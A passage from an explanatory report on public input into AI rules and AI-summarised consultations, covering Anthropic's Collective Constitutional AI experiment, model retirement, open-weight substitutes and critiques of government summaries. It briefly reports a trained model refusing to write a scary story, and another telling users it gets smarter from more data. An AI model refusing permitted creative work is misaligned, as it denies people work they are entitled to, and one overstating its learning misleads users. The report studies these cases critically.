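Another principle favours answers that suggest "learning from mistakes and improvement". When asked whether it could learn new things, the Public model replied "Absolutely!" and said that more data made it smarter. A user could easily take this to mean that it learned from their conversations. The Standard model more accurately replied that it did not change with new experiences. Several other public principles call for honesty, but the constitution does not rank its principles.

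In one case, the model's answer doesn't support the researchers' reading of it. They asked both models whether they agreed with a public principle against giving information without high confidence in it. The researchers count the Public model's answer as agreement and quote its first sentence, which calls accuracy a high priority. The appendix also includes the next sentence, which is closer to disagreement: "withholding or qualifying information simply due to lower confidence could limit transparency".

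### What an outsider lacks

| Needed to repeat the training | Available to outsiders? |
|---|---|
| Both constitutions | Yes |
| BBQ, MMLU, GSM8K and OpinionQA | Yes |
| The base model's weights | No |
| Human feedback on helpfulness | Unclear |
| The training prompts | Not among the files the paper describes |
| Training settings, including the weight on harmlessness | No |
| The Public and Standard models | No |
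| Claude Instant 1.2, for comparison | Not since 6 November 2024 |

The entry on human feedback is uncertain because Anthropic has published some of this feedback. *The Claude 3 Model Family*, Anthropic's technical description of the models it released in March 2024, mentions public data from the fine-tuning of Claude but doesn't make clear whether the two experimental models used the same data.

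Losing Claude Instant 1.2 matters less than the other gaps, because the researchers used it only to check that their training had worked roughly as expected, and its scores are still in the paper. But outsiders can no longer ask it new questions, and it was the only one of the three models ever open to the public.

Outsiders can't rerun the training exactly and never could. Anthropic might be able to, if it kept the data and settings. Outsiders could instead train an open-weight model on both constitutions, which would show whether the public's rules also reduce bias in a different model, but not whether Anthropic reported its own results correctly.

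If Anthropic still has the two models' answers to the BBQ questions, it could publish them without releasing the models. Anyone could then recalculate the bias scores and see how often each model declined to choose.

### What happened to the public's rules

There is no sign that Anthropic released the Public or Standard model or used either in a product. In a December 2023 policy memo, Huang and colleagues describe the work as an experiment and say that the version of Claude deployed at the time used the constitution written by Anthropic.

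Anthropic trained Claude 3 partly on one of the 75 principles from the public process, which tells Claude to be understanding of people with disabilities and accessible to them. Most of the other principles used to train Claude 3 were ones Anthropic had already published in May 2023. Paying users can still talk to Claude 3 Opus in the Claude app.

Anthropic credits the new principle with reducing stereotype bias. Outsiders can measure bias in Claude 3 Opus, but they would need a version of the same model trained without the principle to find out how much the principle reduced that bias.

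### Public input since then

In January 2026 Anthropic replaced its list of principles with a long document that explains its reasoning to Claude. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) says the document is more than 35,000 tokens long. Anthropic argues that a model needs to understand the reasons for its behavior, because it may apply an unexplained rule badly in a situation nobody foresaw. The refusal to write a scary story is a good example of this problem.

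*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which lists several Claude models among its authors, did not come out of a public vote. Anthropic says it sought feedback from outside experts and expects to consult others in fields such as law, philosophy, theology and psychology. Willison counted fifteen named outside reviewers, two of them Catholic clergymen. Anthropic also hopes outsiders will criticise the document, but criticism gives them less influence than a binding vote on its contents. The blogger thezvi, in *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, points out that the constitution doesn't say who has to approve changes.

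Anthropic has also asked far more people about AI than it did in 2023. In a study it published in March 2026, nearly 81,000 Claude users described how they used AI and their hopes and fears about it. Anthropic's *Societal Impacts* page says that the team behind such research uses its findings to change Claude's behaviour. This could give users more influence than the 2023 experiment, which added one principle to Claude's constitution. But the participants were volunteers who already used Claude. The page also doesn't say which changes resulted from their answers, whereas in 2023 anyone could trace a rule from the vote to the constitution.

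The public input stage would be easy to repeat, since Polis is open source and the paper includes the original instructions and starting statements. The resulting list of short rules would fit Anthropic's training less well than it did before, because it would lack the reasons that the company now considers necessary. Organisers could also ask participants for reasons, or let them vote on passages of the current constitution, which anyone may copy and change without permission. Anthropic would still decide whether to train Claude on the outcome.

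Frazier (2026), in *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI*, proposes using government purchasing to put pressure on companies. A council of 100 randomly selected Americans would choose three complete constitutions, and the US government would buy AI models only from companies that had adopted one of them. Members of the public could submit a constitution if they collected 100,000 signatures. In the 2023 pilot, a participant only had to type one sentence and win over the hundred or so people who voted on it.

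## Replacing the closed model with an open-weight one

For most of the pilots, outsiders who want to repeat the model's work now need a different model. If they choose one with open weights, anyone who later doubts the result can rerun exactly the same model. But if the new model produces a different summary from the original, the researcher has to find out whether the change of model caused the difference, since the old model might also have produced a different summary on a second run.

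### How much the choice of model matters

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June versions of GPT-4 from 2023, the year of the first pilots. The March version told prime numbers from composite ones correctly 84 per cent of the time, and the June version 51 per cent. GPT-3.5 got much better at the same task over that period. Whether the Taiwanese ministry used the March or the June version of GPT-4 could therefore have affected its report.

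Chen and colleagues also checked how often a version's answer changed when they repeated a question. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) gives the rates as 2.8 and 7.0 per cent, so chance variation is unlikely to explain a fall of 33 points. The same paper describes a 2026 test of ChatGPT-5, which researchers ran twice, two months apart, under the same API name. In the second run, the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed.

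Dated snapshots of a model are not supposed to change. *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) reports an apparent exception, in which gpt-4o-2024-08-06 evaluated other AI agents. In May 2026 the agents' preferences were strongly linked to the evaluator, with an average score of 1.18 over eight runs. In June the score was exactly zero in all eight runs. The paper concludes that OpenAI must have changed the model without announcing it. OpenAI may have done so, but a fault in the software around the model could also produce eight identical zeros. Researchers who use the remaining GPT-4o snapshots before January should still rerun a few old prompts first, if they have saved outputs to compare.

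The clearest comparison of variation within and between models comes from a different task, judging government policy. In *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms*, Vasilyev (2026) asked five chatbot configurations to score 40 actions by US presidents from −5 to +5, twice a day from 13 September to 12 October 2026. Scores from the same configuration on the same day differed on average by 0.27 to 0.39 points for Claude and Gemini, and by 0.55 for Mistral. Scores from different chatbots differed by 0.67 to 0.88 points, while scores from Claude Opus 5 at two effort settings differed by 0.38.

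Changing the chatbot noticeably changed individual scores but rarely changed the overall verdict. Two configurations gave the same action scores with opposite signs in only 4.3 per cent of comparisons, and all five ranked the last four administrations in the same order. If the same is true of summaries of public comments, a substitute model should usually find the same main worries but may differ on the smaller ones.

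Vasilyev used the companies' consumer apps, which can change without notice. He identified three such changes in a month. On several days, for example, Claude Sonnet 5 gave a later training cutoff date, and its scores changed on exactly those days. He also shuffled the list of actions each day, and scores from consecutive days differed by 0.08 to 0.20 points more than scores from the same day. He attributes most of that extra difference to the shuffling. The order in which a researcher pastes in the comments may therefore affect the results even when the model stays the same.

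### Eighteen models summarise the same opinions

*Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) tests a task much closer to what the pilots did. Its researchers asked 300 Americans for their opinions on each of ten questions, on topics such as tariffs and tipping. Eighteen models then summarised between 10 and 300 opinions at a time, three times each. Another 4,500 people rated a sample of the summaries, and the researchers used most of these ratings to train a small model to score the other summaries. The scores run from 0 to 1 and average four qualities, including neutrality and how well the summary represents each person's opinion.

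| Model | Weights | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | Closed | 0.622 |
| Claude Opus 4 | Closed | 0.614 |
| Qwen3-32B | Open | 0.609 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Closed | 0.594 |
| Qwen3-14B | Open | 0.584 |
| GPT-4o mini | Closed | 0.571 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | Open | 0.550 |

Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, scored within about 0.01 of the best closed models. Organizers could therefore rerun a consultation on a model they can keep without getting a much worse summary. The small differences in the table aren't reliable, though, because the scoring model's correlation with human ratings was only about 0.48, which is still much better than the 0.20 of the best general-purpose chatbot.

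Two summaries with the same quality score can also differ in content. One might leave out the people who worry about cost, and the other those who worry about privacy. So an average quality score is not enough for a councillor checking whether privacy came first.

All the models' summaries also represented people less well if they said their opinion differed from that of most Americans. The researchers asked 1,000 people about this on each of two questions, and the gap was up to 0.08 points on tariffs and about 0.02 on how AI changes people's lives. The tariff gap is slightly larger than the one between the best and worst models in the table. If a 2023 summary neglected a minority, a newer model might neglect it too, so agreement between the two would not show that the minority was well represented.

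*When Models Disagree* (2026) likens changing models to changing human labellers. It recommends keeping each model's label for a public comment, with the model's name, so reviewers can see where the models disagreed.

### What goes wrong in replications

Researchers in other fields have tried to repeat work that relied on closed models. *Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance* (2025) started with 69 software engineering articles that had used OpenAI's services and could partly reproduce only two. Retired models were the only obstacle specific to language models. The others included missing files, poor documentation and broken code, and eight studies hadn't named their model. An open-weight substitute would solve only the problem of retired models.

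Four of the eight models in *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (2026) went out of service a month after the measurements. The authors could still redo much of their analysis because they had saved 293 raw outputs. They also withdrew an earlier claim that two families of models were inaccessible. Models in both families write out their reasoning before they answer, which can take longer than a script allows. A researcher who puts a new model into a 2023 script could also wrongly conclude that it is inaccessible.

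*Revisiting Feedback-Driven LLM Code Repair* (2026) repeated an earlier study with the October 2024 snapshot of Claude 3.5 Sonnet before Anthropic withdrew that model. It warns that differences of a few percentage points are easy to overinterpret and recommends reporting confidence intervals.

### Open weights for sorting and summarising

Grouping comments is the easiest of the pilots' tasks to move to an open-weight model. *The GDN-CC Dataset* (2026) groups contributions to a French national consultation much as Talk to the City does, but with a small multilingual embedding model that anyone can download. Anyone who keeps the model and settings can repeat the grouping without going through a vendor.

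The paper also tested whether rewriting the contributions first improves the groups. A language model compared groups based on people's original wording with groups based on clarified versions of the same arguments, and chose the second in 90 per cent of cases. It was given the original wording for both, so the clearer text itself can't have influenced its choice. But no people judged the groups in this comparison, and the rewriting brings back a language model whose choices somebody has to check.

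In Japan, the software engineer Takahiro Anno and his team adapted Talk to the City into kouchou-ai (roughly "broad listening AI"), which they released in March 2025. Anno's *デジタル民主主義に関する取組紹介*, which presented the plan to the Cabinet Secretariat, cites Talk to the City's earlier use in preparing Tokyo's long-term strategy. Nishio's *public information AI* lists the main additions. Readers can open a large group to see the smaller groups inside it, and the software can pick out dense clusters of similar opinions. Staff who can't program can make a report by uploading a spreadsheet.

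Kouchou-ai is open source and uses Docker, which makes it easy to install locally, but the language model may run elsewhere. Nishio doesn't name the model, and an open-source program can still send every comment to a closed model, as Talk to the City did in 2023. A city should find out where the tool sends comments before relying on it for a repeatable report.

*県民の多様な声の可視化をAIで支援する『ブロードリスニング』の検証結果について* describes a trial in which Iwate Prefecture, in northern Japan, ran kouchou-ai on residents' comments from workshops about happiness and on comments collected from schoolchildren in the 2023 financial year. Because the prefecture had kept the comments, it was able to analyse them with a tool that didn't exist when the children made theirs, and it could repeat the analysis with a different model.

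Smaller open-weight models can also help people take part. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) describes a system that simplifies difficult text for participants. A model with 300 million parameters predicts what kind of simplification a sentence needs, and Salamandra, an open-weight model with 8 billion parameters, receives this prediction along with the text. The team chose Salamandra because it was better at the project's languages (Catalan, Italian, Spanish and English).

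### An open-weight Habermas Machine

*Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs* (2025) ran the Habermas Machine's procedure on Gemma 2 9B, an open-weight Google model with about an eighth as many parameters as the original model. It tested whether the group statement improves when the model writes more drafts to choose from.

No participants rated the results. The main measure was perplexity, which shows how unexpected a text is to a model. For a statement of *n* tokens, it is usually defined as

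$$\mathrm{PPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} \ln p_t\right)$$

where *p<sub>t</sub>* is the probability the model gave to token *t*. In this case the probabilities depend on a participant's opinion, so a low value should mean that the statement sounds like something this person might say. A perplexity of 15 means that the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it had to choose among 15 equally likely tokens. The "egalitarian" version used in the paper focuses on the person whom the statement fits worst.

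| Drafts | Perplexity measured with Gemma 2 9B | Perplexity measured with Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15.5 | 12.2 |
| 5 | 17.1 | 12.5 |
| 10 | 17.4 | 11.7 |
| 20 | 19.6 | 13.4 |
| 50 | 15.6 | 12.8 |

More drafts made no clear difference. A simpler method that writes several statements and keeps the best one scored better every time. Choosing among drafts helped a lot in the original machine, but that machine used a specially trained reward model to choose. Without a good prediction of what people want, extra drafts probably help little, which would also fit the poor result with an untrained Gemini 1.5 Pro.

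However, perplexity may be the wrong measure. A statement can sound like something a participant would write and still be unacceptable to them, and people may welcome a compromise that none of them would have written. The experiment shows that the procedure runs on a model small enough for a good desktop computer, but it does not show whether people would like the statements the model produces.

### Training open models on a constitution

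Zhang (2025), in *Constitution or Collapse?*, applied Anthropic's Constitutional AI method to Llama 3-8B. Anthropic had used a model of about 52 billion parameters, so it wasn't clear that one with 8 billion could usefully criticise and correct itself. The training reduced the success rate of harmful requests by 40.8 per cent, but it also lowered helpfulness by 9.8 per cent. The final model showed signs of collapse, in which a model gets worse by learning from its own poor output.

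This suggests that a team repeating Collective Constitutional AI should use a larger model, or at least a larger grader. Anthropic also had trouble balancing the two goals, and a small open-weight model might fail for reasons that have nothing to do with the public's rules.

*C3AI* (2025) offers a tool that Huang and colleagues lacked. It tests how well a model follows each principle after training, and its code is public. A team could use it to check whether a model trained on the public's constitution follows the rule about accessibility, for example, instead of relying on a few sample answers.

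The closest open-weight counterpart to Anthropic's experiment is Apertus, a publicly funded Swiss model. *Apertus* (2025) describes a Swiss AI Charter of eleven articles. The developers surveyed people about the charter, and respondents ranked the article on knowledge and reasoning as by far the most important, with collective decision-making and long-term sustainability near the bottom. The developers then gave Qwen3-32B the whole charter and had it score possible answers to controversial questions by how well they followed it. They used these scores to train Apertus.

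In the Swiss pilot, an open-weight grader did the job that one of Anthropic's own models did in 2023, and outsiders can download both the grader and the finished model. But the public had less influence, because the Swiss respondents judged articles that were already written, whereas the Americans wrote and voted on statements that became the rules. *Living constitutions* (2026) proposes that participants repeatedly draft, test and revise the constitution of a government-sponsored model, which would be closer to the American process.

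### Testing whether two models differ

In the earlier example, a councillor doubts a city's summary of 100 residents' comments on chatbots. The original model is no longer available, and she has two possible substitutes, A and B. She should compare them in five steps.

1. Decide what to look for before running anything, such as whether a summary mentions privacy, cost or the loss of human staff.
2. Give both models the same comments and prompt 50 times, shuffling the comments before each run and using the same 50 orders for both.
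3. Remove the models' names and have a person mark which worries each summary mentions.
4. For each model, compare every pair of its summaries and count how often one mentions the worry and the other doesn't. This is the variation within the model.
5. Compare every summary by A with every summary by B in the same way. This is the variation between the models.

The models differ on a worry only if the variation between them is greater than the average variation within them. If *k<sub>A</sub>* of A's *n* summaries mention the worry and *k<sub>B</sub>* of B's do, the two quantities are

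$$W_A = \frac{k_A(n-k_A)}{n(n-1)/2}, \qquad B_{AB} = \frac{k_A(n-k_B) + k_B(n-k_A)}{n^2}$$

The formula for *W<sub>B</sub>* is the same as for *W<sub>A</sub>*, with *k<sub>B</sub>* in place of *k<sub>A</sub>*. The numbers in this table are invented.

| Worry | A's summaries that mention it | B's summaries that mention it | Pairs that differ within A | Pairs that differ within B | Pairs that differ between A and B |
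|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy | 45 of 50 | 44 of 50 | 18% | 22% | 20% |
| Cost | 30 of 50 | 25 of 50 | 49% | 51% | 50% |
| Loss of staff | 40 of 50 | 10 of 50 | 33% | 33% | 68% |

The models' outputs agree about privacy. On cost, half the mixed pairs (one output from each model) differ, but pairs from the same model differ just as often. The models show a real difference only on the loss of staff, where mixed pairs differ 68 per cent of the time, twice as often as pairs from the same model.

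With many runs, the gap between the two kinds of variation is roughly the square of the difference in how often the models mention the worry. For the loss of staff, that is (0.8 − 0.2)², or 0.36. Squaring makes small differences much smaller, and chance can easily produce a small gap. To check for this, the councillor can shuffle the labels "A" and "B" among the 100 summaries a thousand times and count how often the shuffled gap is at least as large as the real one. With 50 runs of each model, she should be cautious about any worry whose mention rates differ by less than about 20 percentage points.

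The same test works for training. A team using open weights could train three models on each of the two constitutions from Anthropic's experiment, then compare the models' bias scores within each constitution and between the two.

The test can't show which model is right about the staff. To find out, the councillor has to read the comments or have someone label a sample by hand. *Measuring Public Participation in Local Government* (2026) uses human labels this way to check a closed model that identifies speakers in recordings of city council meetings. According to the paper, the model will probably change, so the code is being released to let others measure its accuracy again, and the human labels will remain useful after the model is gone.

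### When only the old outputs remain

For the 2023 model, the councillor has only the city's published summary to compare the substitutes with. Suppose that summary doesn't mention the loss of staff. Model B leaves this out in 80 per cent of runs and model A in 20 per cent, so the published summary looks more like B's output, but A could also produce one like it.

If the city had saved 50 summaries and 38 of them mentioned the staff, she could compare the old model with A and B the way she compared them with each other. She would find that the old model behaved almost exactly like A and that the city had published an unusual draft.

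Some pilots left many small outputs instead of one long one, which makes it easier to compare a substitute with the original model. For example, GPT-4's human rights check of the medical guidelines in Collective Dialogues produced 330 labels. If a substitute's labels differed on 15 of them, or under 5 per cent, the difference would be within the range by which the 2023 models' own answers varied in Chen and colleagues' tests. A difference on 100 would be hard to explain by chance. This is only a rough guide, because those tests used different questions and nobody can now measure how consistent GPT-4 was on this task.

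### What open weights cost

Memory is usually the first limit on running an open-weight model. The weights of a model with *N* parameters, each stored in *b* bits, take up about *Nb*/8 bytes. A 70-billion-parameter model needs 140 GB at 16 bits and 35 GB at 4 bits. Quantisation, which stores the weights in fewer bits, lets large models fit on ordinary machines. But it rounds the weights and can change the answers, so a repeatable study has to keep the exact quantised file.

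A running model also needs memory for the text it is processing. According to the software company Pinggy's *Best Local LLM Tools and Models in 2026* (2026), Qwen3.8-27B needs 16 to 19 GB at 4 bits and gpt-oss-120b about 66 GB. The first fits on a good gaming computer, and the second needs a much more expensive machine.

Someone who doesn't want to buy hardware can rent access to an open-weight model. In early 2025, *Sustainability via LLM Right-sizing* (2025) found prices below $1 per million tokens for models such as Llama 3.3 70B, compared with $10 to more than $150 for some closed ones. If each of the councillor's runs uses 5,500 tokens, fifty runs would cost less than 28 cents with the open-weight model. If the host stops offering the model, another company can offer the same weights.

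Local hardware is more useful when the input is private, such as focus group recordings. *Agentic coding without the cloud* (2026) used open-weight models to prepare data from long-running population studies without sending anything to an outside company. The models reproduced people's work fairly well, but the best ones needed powerful computers, and the paper still recommends that a person review the code.

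Staff time will often cost more than the computing, because somebody has to install the model, adapt the old prompts and read the results. Marking 100 summaries at two minutes each takes more than three hours.

Language may be a bigger problem than money. A small model that summarises English well may do worse in other languages, and a ranking based on American opinions won't show this. *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries* (2025) tests for this kind of gap with a design that would also work for consultations. Open and closed models summarise the same European Parliament debates twice, once from the English transcript and once from the original languages, to test whether a speaker's language affects how well the summary covers what they said.

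Some governments already test open models in their own languages. *From Values to Benchmarks* (2026) compares more than 30 models in Dutch for the City of Amsterdam, including Apertus and OLMo 2, whose developers have published their training data as well as the weights. A researcher could look in that data for the source of a bias, which can't be found from the weights alone. In the city's overview, OLMo 2 used 30 per cent more energy than Qwen3-32B, although the two are about the same size. *MÖVE* (2026) does similar work for German public administration and focuses on models that offices can run themselves. Neither tests how well models summarise public comments, so a city would still have to try its chosen model on its own consultation.

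Japan plans to avoid depending on any one model. A plan published by the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications calls for the Digital Agency to compare several models, including Japanese ones, in the 2026 financial year. The following year, the agency is to develop a system that can switch models if the company behind one fails or withdraws. Switching would keep a service running, but a consultation would also need a record of which model produced which summary.

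Finally, some models described as open are only partly open. *Opening up ChatGPT* (Liesenfeld, Lopez and Dingemanse, 2023) examined 15 projects that presented themselves as alternatives to ChatGPT. At most half had released the human feedback used in training, and several relied on closed models. Licences can also conflict. The Falcon models were offered for commercial use, although their training included data from Baize, whose terms prohibited commercial use. Many newer models have clearer terms, but a city that hires a company to run its consultation should check that the licence covers the company too, and keep a copy of the licence with the weights.

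## What a public process loses when its model cannot be checked

Whether an open-weight model is worth a city's staff time depends partly on who might later challenge the summary and what else they could check it against.

### The argument for repeatability

Suppose one of the 100 residents in the earlier example is deaf. She wrote that she relies on a clerk who knows sign language, but the city's summary says only that "some residents prefer dealing with staff". She complains that the summary describes her need as a preference.

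When a city's summary leaves out a commenter's point, she may be able to test whether the omission was chance. If the model is still in service and the city has published its prompt and the comments, she can run the summary many times to see whether the model and prompt regularly drop comments like hers. Once the model is gone, she can still prove the omission with her own comment, but she can't show whether it was chance or part of a pattern.

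Participants are worse off if the consultation's sponsor also owns the model. Only Anthropic could repeat the training in Collective Constitutional AI, and only Google DeepMind could run the original Habermas Machine. If a participant complained, the company would decide whether to investigate, which records to use and whether to publish the findings. It might do this honestly, but outsiders would have to trust it for both the process and the audit.

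### Nobody can rerun a citizens' assembly

Public processes without AI are not repeatable either. Nobody can reconvene the 200 members of a citizens' assembly with the opinions they started with, and a new sample might recommend something else. Few people consider citizens' assemblies illegitimate for this reason, so it seems unfair to demand repeatability from a consultation that used a model.

This is a good reply to anyone who insists on identical results, but a weaker one to the deaf resident, who wants someone to account for a sentence about her. Assembly members normally vote on their recommendations, and they can say publicly if the final report misstates them. The official who wrote the report can explain a choice, although such explanations aren't always reliable.

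Human analysts are inconsistent too, as tests of the British government tool Consult show. *Consult Evaluation* (Makinson, Lowe and colleagues, 2025) describes how the tool uses AI to find themes in the answers to each consultation question and then matches every response to them. The researchers tested it on a Scottish Government consultation about regulating non-surgical cosmetic procedures. The tool ran on GPT-4 through Microsoft's Azure cloud, according to UKAuthority's *i.AI claims early success for Consult AI tool*, and experts also reviewed the responses by hand.

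Consult got an F1 score of 0.76, a measure that combines two kinds of accuracy:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

Here *P* is the share of the tool's labels that the reviewers agreed with, and *R* is the share of the reviewers' labels that the tool found. If the tool and the reviewers each attach 100 labels and 76 match, *P*, *R* and the F1 score are all 0.76. The differences between the two sets of labels had a negligible effect on how the themes ranked. That is good enough for a minister who wants to know the public's main worries, but not for someone whose response was put under the wrong theme.

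In another test, Consult agreed with at least one of two expert groups almost 83 per cent of the time, while the groups agreed with each other only 55 per cent of the time, according to the UK government's *Ground-breaking use of AI saves taxpayers’ money and delivers greater government efficiency*. This comparison favours Consult because it had two chances to match. If it had copied the first group's answers, it would have scored 100 per cent while agreeing with the second group only 55 per cent of the time.

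A fairer figure is the tool's average agreement with a single group, which is between about 60 and 69 per cent if every comparison is a plain match or mismatch. The average is 0.83 − *y*/2, where *y* is the share of cases in which the tool matched exactly one group. The groups differed in 45 per cent of cases, so *y* is at most 0.45. The tool can have matched both groups only in the other 55 per cent, so *y* is at least 0.83 − 0.55, or 0.28.

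That is still above 55 per cent, so replacing the model with one human analyst wouldn't necessarily give the resident a more reliable summary. But when two groups of analysts work separately, anyone can look up the cases on which they disagree, which isn't possible with a single run of a model.

### Checking a summary without the model

Polis votes remain valid whatever happens to a model, and readers can compare a quotation with the original comment. Critics of a Canadian consultation made considerable progress this way, even though they couldn't rerun the government's analysis.

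In October 2025 the ministry Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada (ISED) asked the public 26 questions about a new national AI strategy. ISED's *Engagements on Canada's Next AI Strategy* (2026) summarises more than 64,600 responses from over 11,300 participants, along with 32 reports from an expert task force. ISED used survey software and four language models (Cohere Command A, OpenAI GPT-5 nano, Anthropic Claude Haiku and Google Gemini Flash) to look for common themes. Human reviewers then "validated and refined" the analysis, which ISED calls "thorough" and "unbiased".

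Those names don't identify exact snapshots, and several models have had the name Claude Haiku. In *Canada's new AI strategy is off to a bad start*, Attard-Frost adds that it is unclear what prompts and classification criteria ISED used, or how its reviewers checked the results. Some of the summary's wording came directly from the models, but ISED doesn't say which parts. Outsiders therefore could not rerun the analysis exactly, even on the day the summary came out. ISED owned none of the four models, which shows that a sponsor can control an audit just by keeping its prompts private, and open weights wouldn't have changed that.

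Still, the ministry had published the experts' reports. Geist (2026), in *An Illusion of Consensus*, compared them with the ministry's summary and found that it left out many of their disagreements. For example, some experts wanted regulation quickly, while others warned that broad rules would slow the use of AI and put Canadian companies at a disadvantage. He argues that the summary presents trust as a goal everyone shares.

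Geist summarised the reports with ChatGPT and Perplexity, so his comparison also relies on AI, but readers can check it against the same reports. He overstates his claim that the summary doesn't engage with the view that government contracts help AI companies more than grants do. The summary does call on the government to be an "anchor customer" and to modernise its purchasing. But it lists grants alongside these ideas without weighing one against the other, which supports his broader complaint. He also can't tell whether the models or the officials removed the disagreements, because he doesn't have the models' output from before the officials edited it.

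Journalists checked the public's responses with a simple keyword count. BetaKit's *We ran the numbers on Canada’s AI consultation* reports that 35.6 per cent of entries used language about economic benefits and 34.6 per cent used language about harms. The ministry had given no such figures. The count is crude because it treats "privacy" as a harm even if the writer thinks the fears are exaggerated. BetaKit also suggests that the ministry overstated the importance of productivity by discussing AI adoption second, when only 21 per cent of entries mentioned productivity. That is less convincing, because the summary's eight headings seem to be the eight subjects the ministry had asked about, so their order may not reflect importance.

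Checking 64,600 responses by hand, at 30 seconds each, would take one person 538 hours, or more than 13 working weeks. Publishing responses can expose people. Attard-Frost warns that the Canadian data, although names have been removed, still contain job descriptions and personal stories that could identify someone.

A ministry could make it much easier for individuals to complain by sending each participant the themes assigned to their response. The deaf resident would notice a wrong label in a few seconds, even if the model no longer existed.

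### Letting participants approve the text

The origin of a text may matter less if the public votes on it. In Collective Dialogues, GPT-4 drafted the clauses, but about 1,000 people voted on the finished guidelines. OpenAI reports that combining AI with expert selection or a final vote made the process more efficient while people still saw it as trustworthy.

Konya and colleagues asked participants at each stage whether they would trust the process to produce a policy that reflected informed public consensus. In the opening discussions, 69 per cent said yes, compared with 76 per cent of people who commented on a draft and 82 per cent of those who voted at the end. The vote may have increased trust, but each stage had different participants, and the final voters had also seen a more polished text. To isolate the effect of the vote, the team would have needed a group that saw the same text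 without voting on it.

These participants may not have known how much AI was involved. Just before the question, one group saw an explanation, reproduced in the paper, that reads "we identified points of consensus and created an initial policy" and doesn't mention GPT-4. The organisers may have mentioned it earlier in the session. If they didn't, the answers are weak evidence of whether people trust a process in which a model drafts the rules.

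Other participants in OpenAI's grant programme wanted to know when and how a process used AI. Two of the teams, Deliberation at Scale and Recursive Public, also encountered caution about how much power democratic institutions should give to AI systems and their developers. Organisers should therefore explain the model's role before asking people to approve its output.

The organisers of Collective Dialogues chose which of GPT-4's clauses to keep, so voters could not approve any that were left out. Konya and colleagues acknowledge that biased or ignorant organisers could damage the legitimacy of the process. As a partial safeguard, they showed voters a "citizens' statement" with participants' reasons for and against the policy.

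A majority vote on the guidelines gives a minority little protection against an unfair summary. According to OpenAI, every Collective Dialogues session included a few people who strongly opposed any restriction on what AI assistants could answer, and they were always outvoted. They have the most reason to ask whether GPT-4 summarised the discussion fairly, since the guidelines could pass easily without their support.

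### Output that nobody voted on

The table shows what participants had approved by the time others used or published the result.

| Result | What participants approved | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| Collective Dialogues guidelines | Every clause and the whole text | The team presented them to OpenAI |
| Habermas Machine statement | The winner among the statements they saw | Researchers measured agreement |
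| Talk to the City report in Taiwan | Nothing | Readers could use it alongside the Polis results |
| Canadian summary | Nothing | The ministry used the input for its AI strategy |
| Anthropic's Public model | The rules, but not the chatbot's behaviour | Anthropic tested it |

Losing the model does the least damage where people voted on the text itself, because their approval stands even if nobody can find out why the model chose a particular phrase. When a summary goes straight to officials, participants haven't approved it, and the government may have acted on it before any of them notices a mistake.

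People can approve a training rule without approving its consequences. The Americans who supported the "least scary" rule did not vote on whether a chatbot should refuse to write a horror story. Anthropic could have shown them sample answers from the trained model and asked them to vote again. Without that second vote or access to the model, outsiders can't tell how well its behaviour matched what people meant.

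Most government consultation tools produce summaries or labels for officials, so human checking matters more. Consult sorted over 50,000 responses in two hours, and experts spent another 22 hours verifying the results, according to Public Sector Executive's *Government AI Tool delivering efficiency improvements*. If those 22 hours are the total staff time, they average about 1.6 seconds per response, so the experts can't have read every response. Checking a sample can be reasonable, but the government should publish the sample size and the errors it found.

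In another government's consultation on regulating AI in high-risk settings, AI tools helped staff review the submissions, but people still read and checked every one, according to the OECD's *AI Consultation Summary* (2026). Local councils in England tried the PlanAI tool on responses to their planning proposals. MHCLG Digital's *Using AI to support faster local plan consultation analysis* (2026) concludes that the tool helps with large volumes of responses but works best with quality assurance and professional oversight.

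### Who chose the Habermas Machine's aims

A rerun can show whether a model's output was typical, but not whether the model was given the right task. Palomo Hernández, for example, criticises choices that Google DeepMind made before any participant wrote anything.

Palomo Hernández begins with the questions. The researchers removed any that seemed likely to attract extremist or offensive comments. He objects that they never define "extremist" or "offensive", so a small team decided what other people could discuss. The political scientist Robert Dahl argued that the members of a democratic association should control its agenda. But Palomo Hernández concedes that the questions aren't strictly part of the machine, and another organiser could let participants choose their own.

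He also objects to the Habermas Machine's focus on agreement. Habermas called consensus "unattainable" and cared more about people giving each other reasons, with every conclusion open to later challenge. The machine's participants never argue with each other, and a session can't end with the finding that their positions are irreconcilable.

Palomo Hernández goes too far when he says the machine has failed if it doesn't produce agreement. In the first cohort of the main experiments, most groups were still not unanimous at the end, and the researchers reported this. But ranking several statements always puts one first, even if people dislike them all. A city that published only the winning statement could make a divided group look united, so it should publish the participants' ratings too.

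His criticism of the machine's definition of fairness is partly out of date, because it concerns the 2022 version, which used average scores, while the later machine uses a ranked election.

Finally, he argues that publicity about a socially useful AI tool could make the public less keen on regulation, which would benefit Google. He offers no evidence that this motive affected the design, but says it would be irresponsible to assume that Google's interests had no influence.

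Other critics are less hostile. Volpe, in *Toward an Artificial Deliberation?*, accepts that AI can help deliberation but questions what kind of agreement it produces and whether that agreement includes everyone's moral views. *Computation and Deliberation*, in Communications of the ACM, calls the experimental findings statistically sound and argues that AI should support the human side of deliberation.

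The designers see the machine as a possible aid to citizens' assemblies that could save time and money and avoid a human mediator's biases. They accept that "a plurality of views may persist" after deliberation, and in 2022 they called for more research on the risks before anyone used such a system. Bakker said at a Boston event in February 2025 that democracy relies on deliberation and that meaningful deliberation is becoming harder (The GovLab, *The Peacemaking Machine*, 2025). If he is right, it may be fairer to compare the machine with no discussion than with Habermas's ideal.

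### Four kinds of vendor dependence

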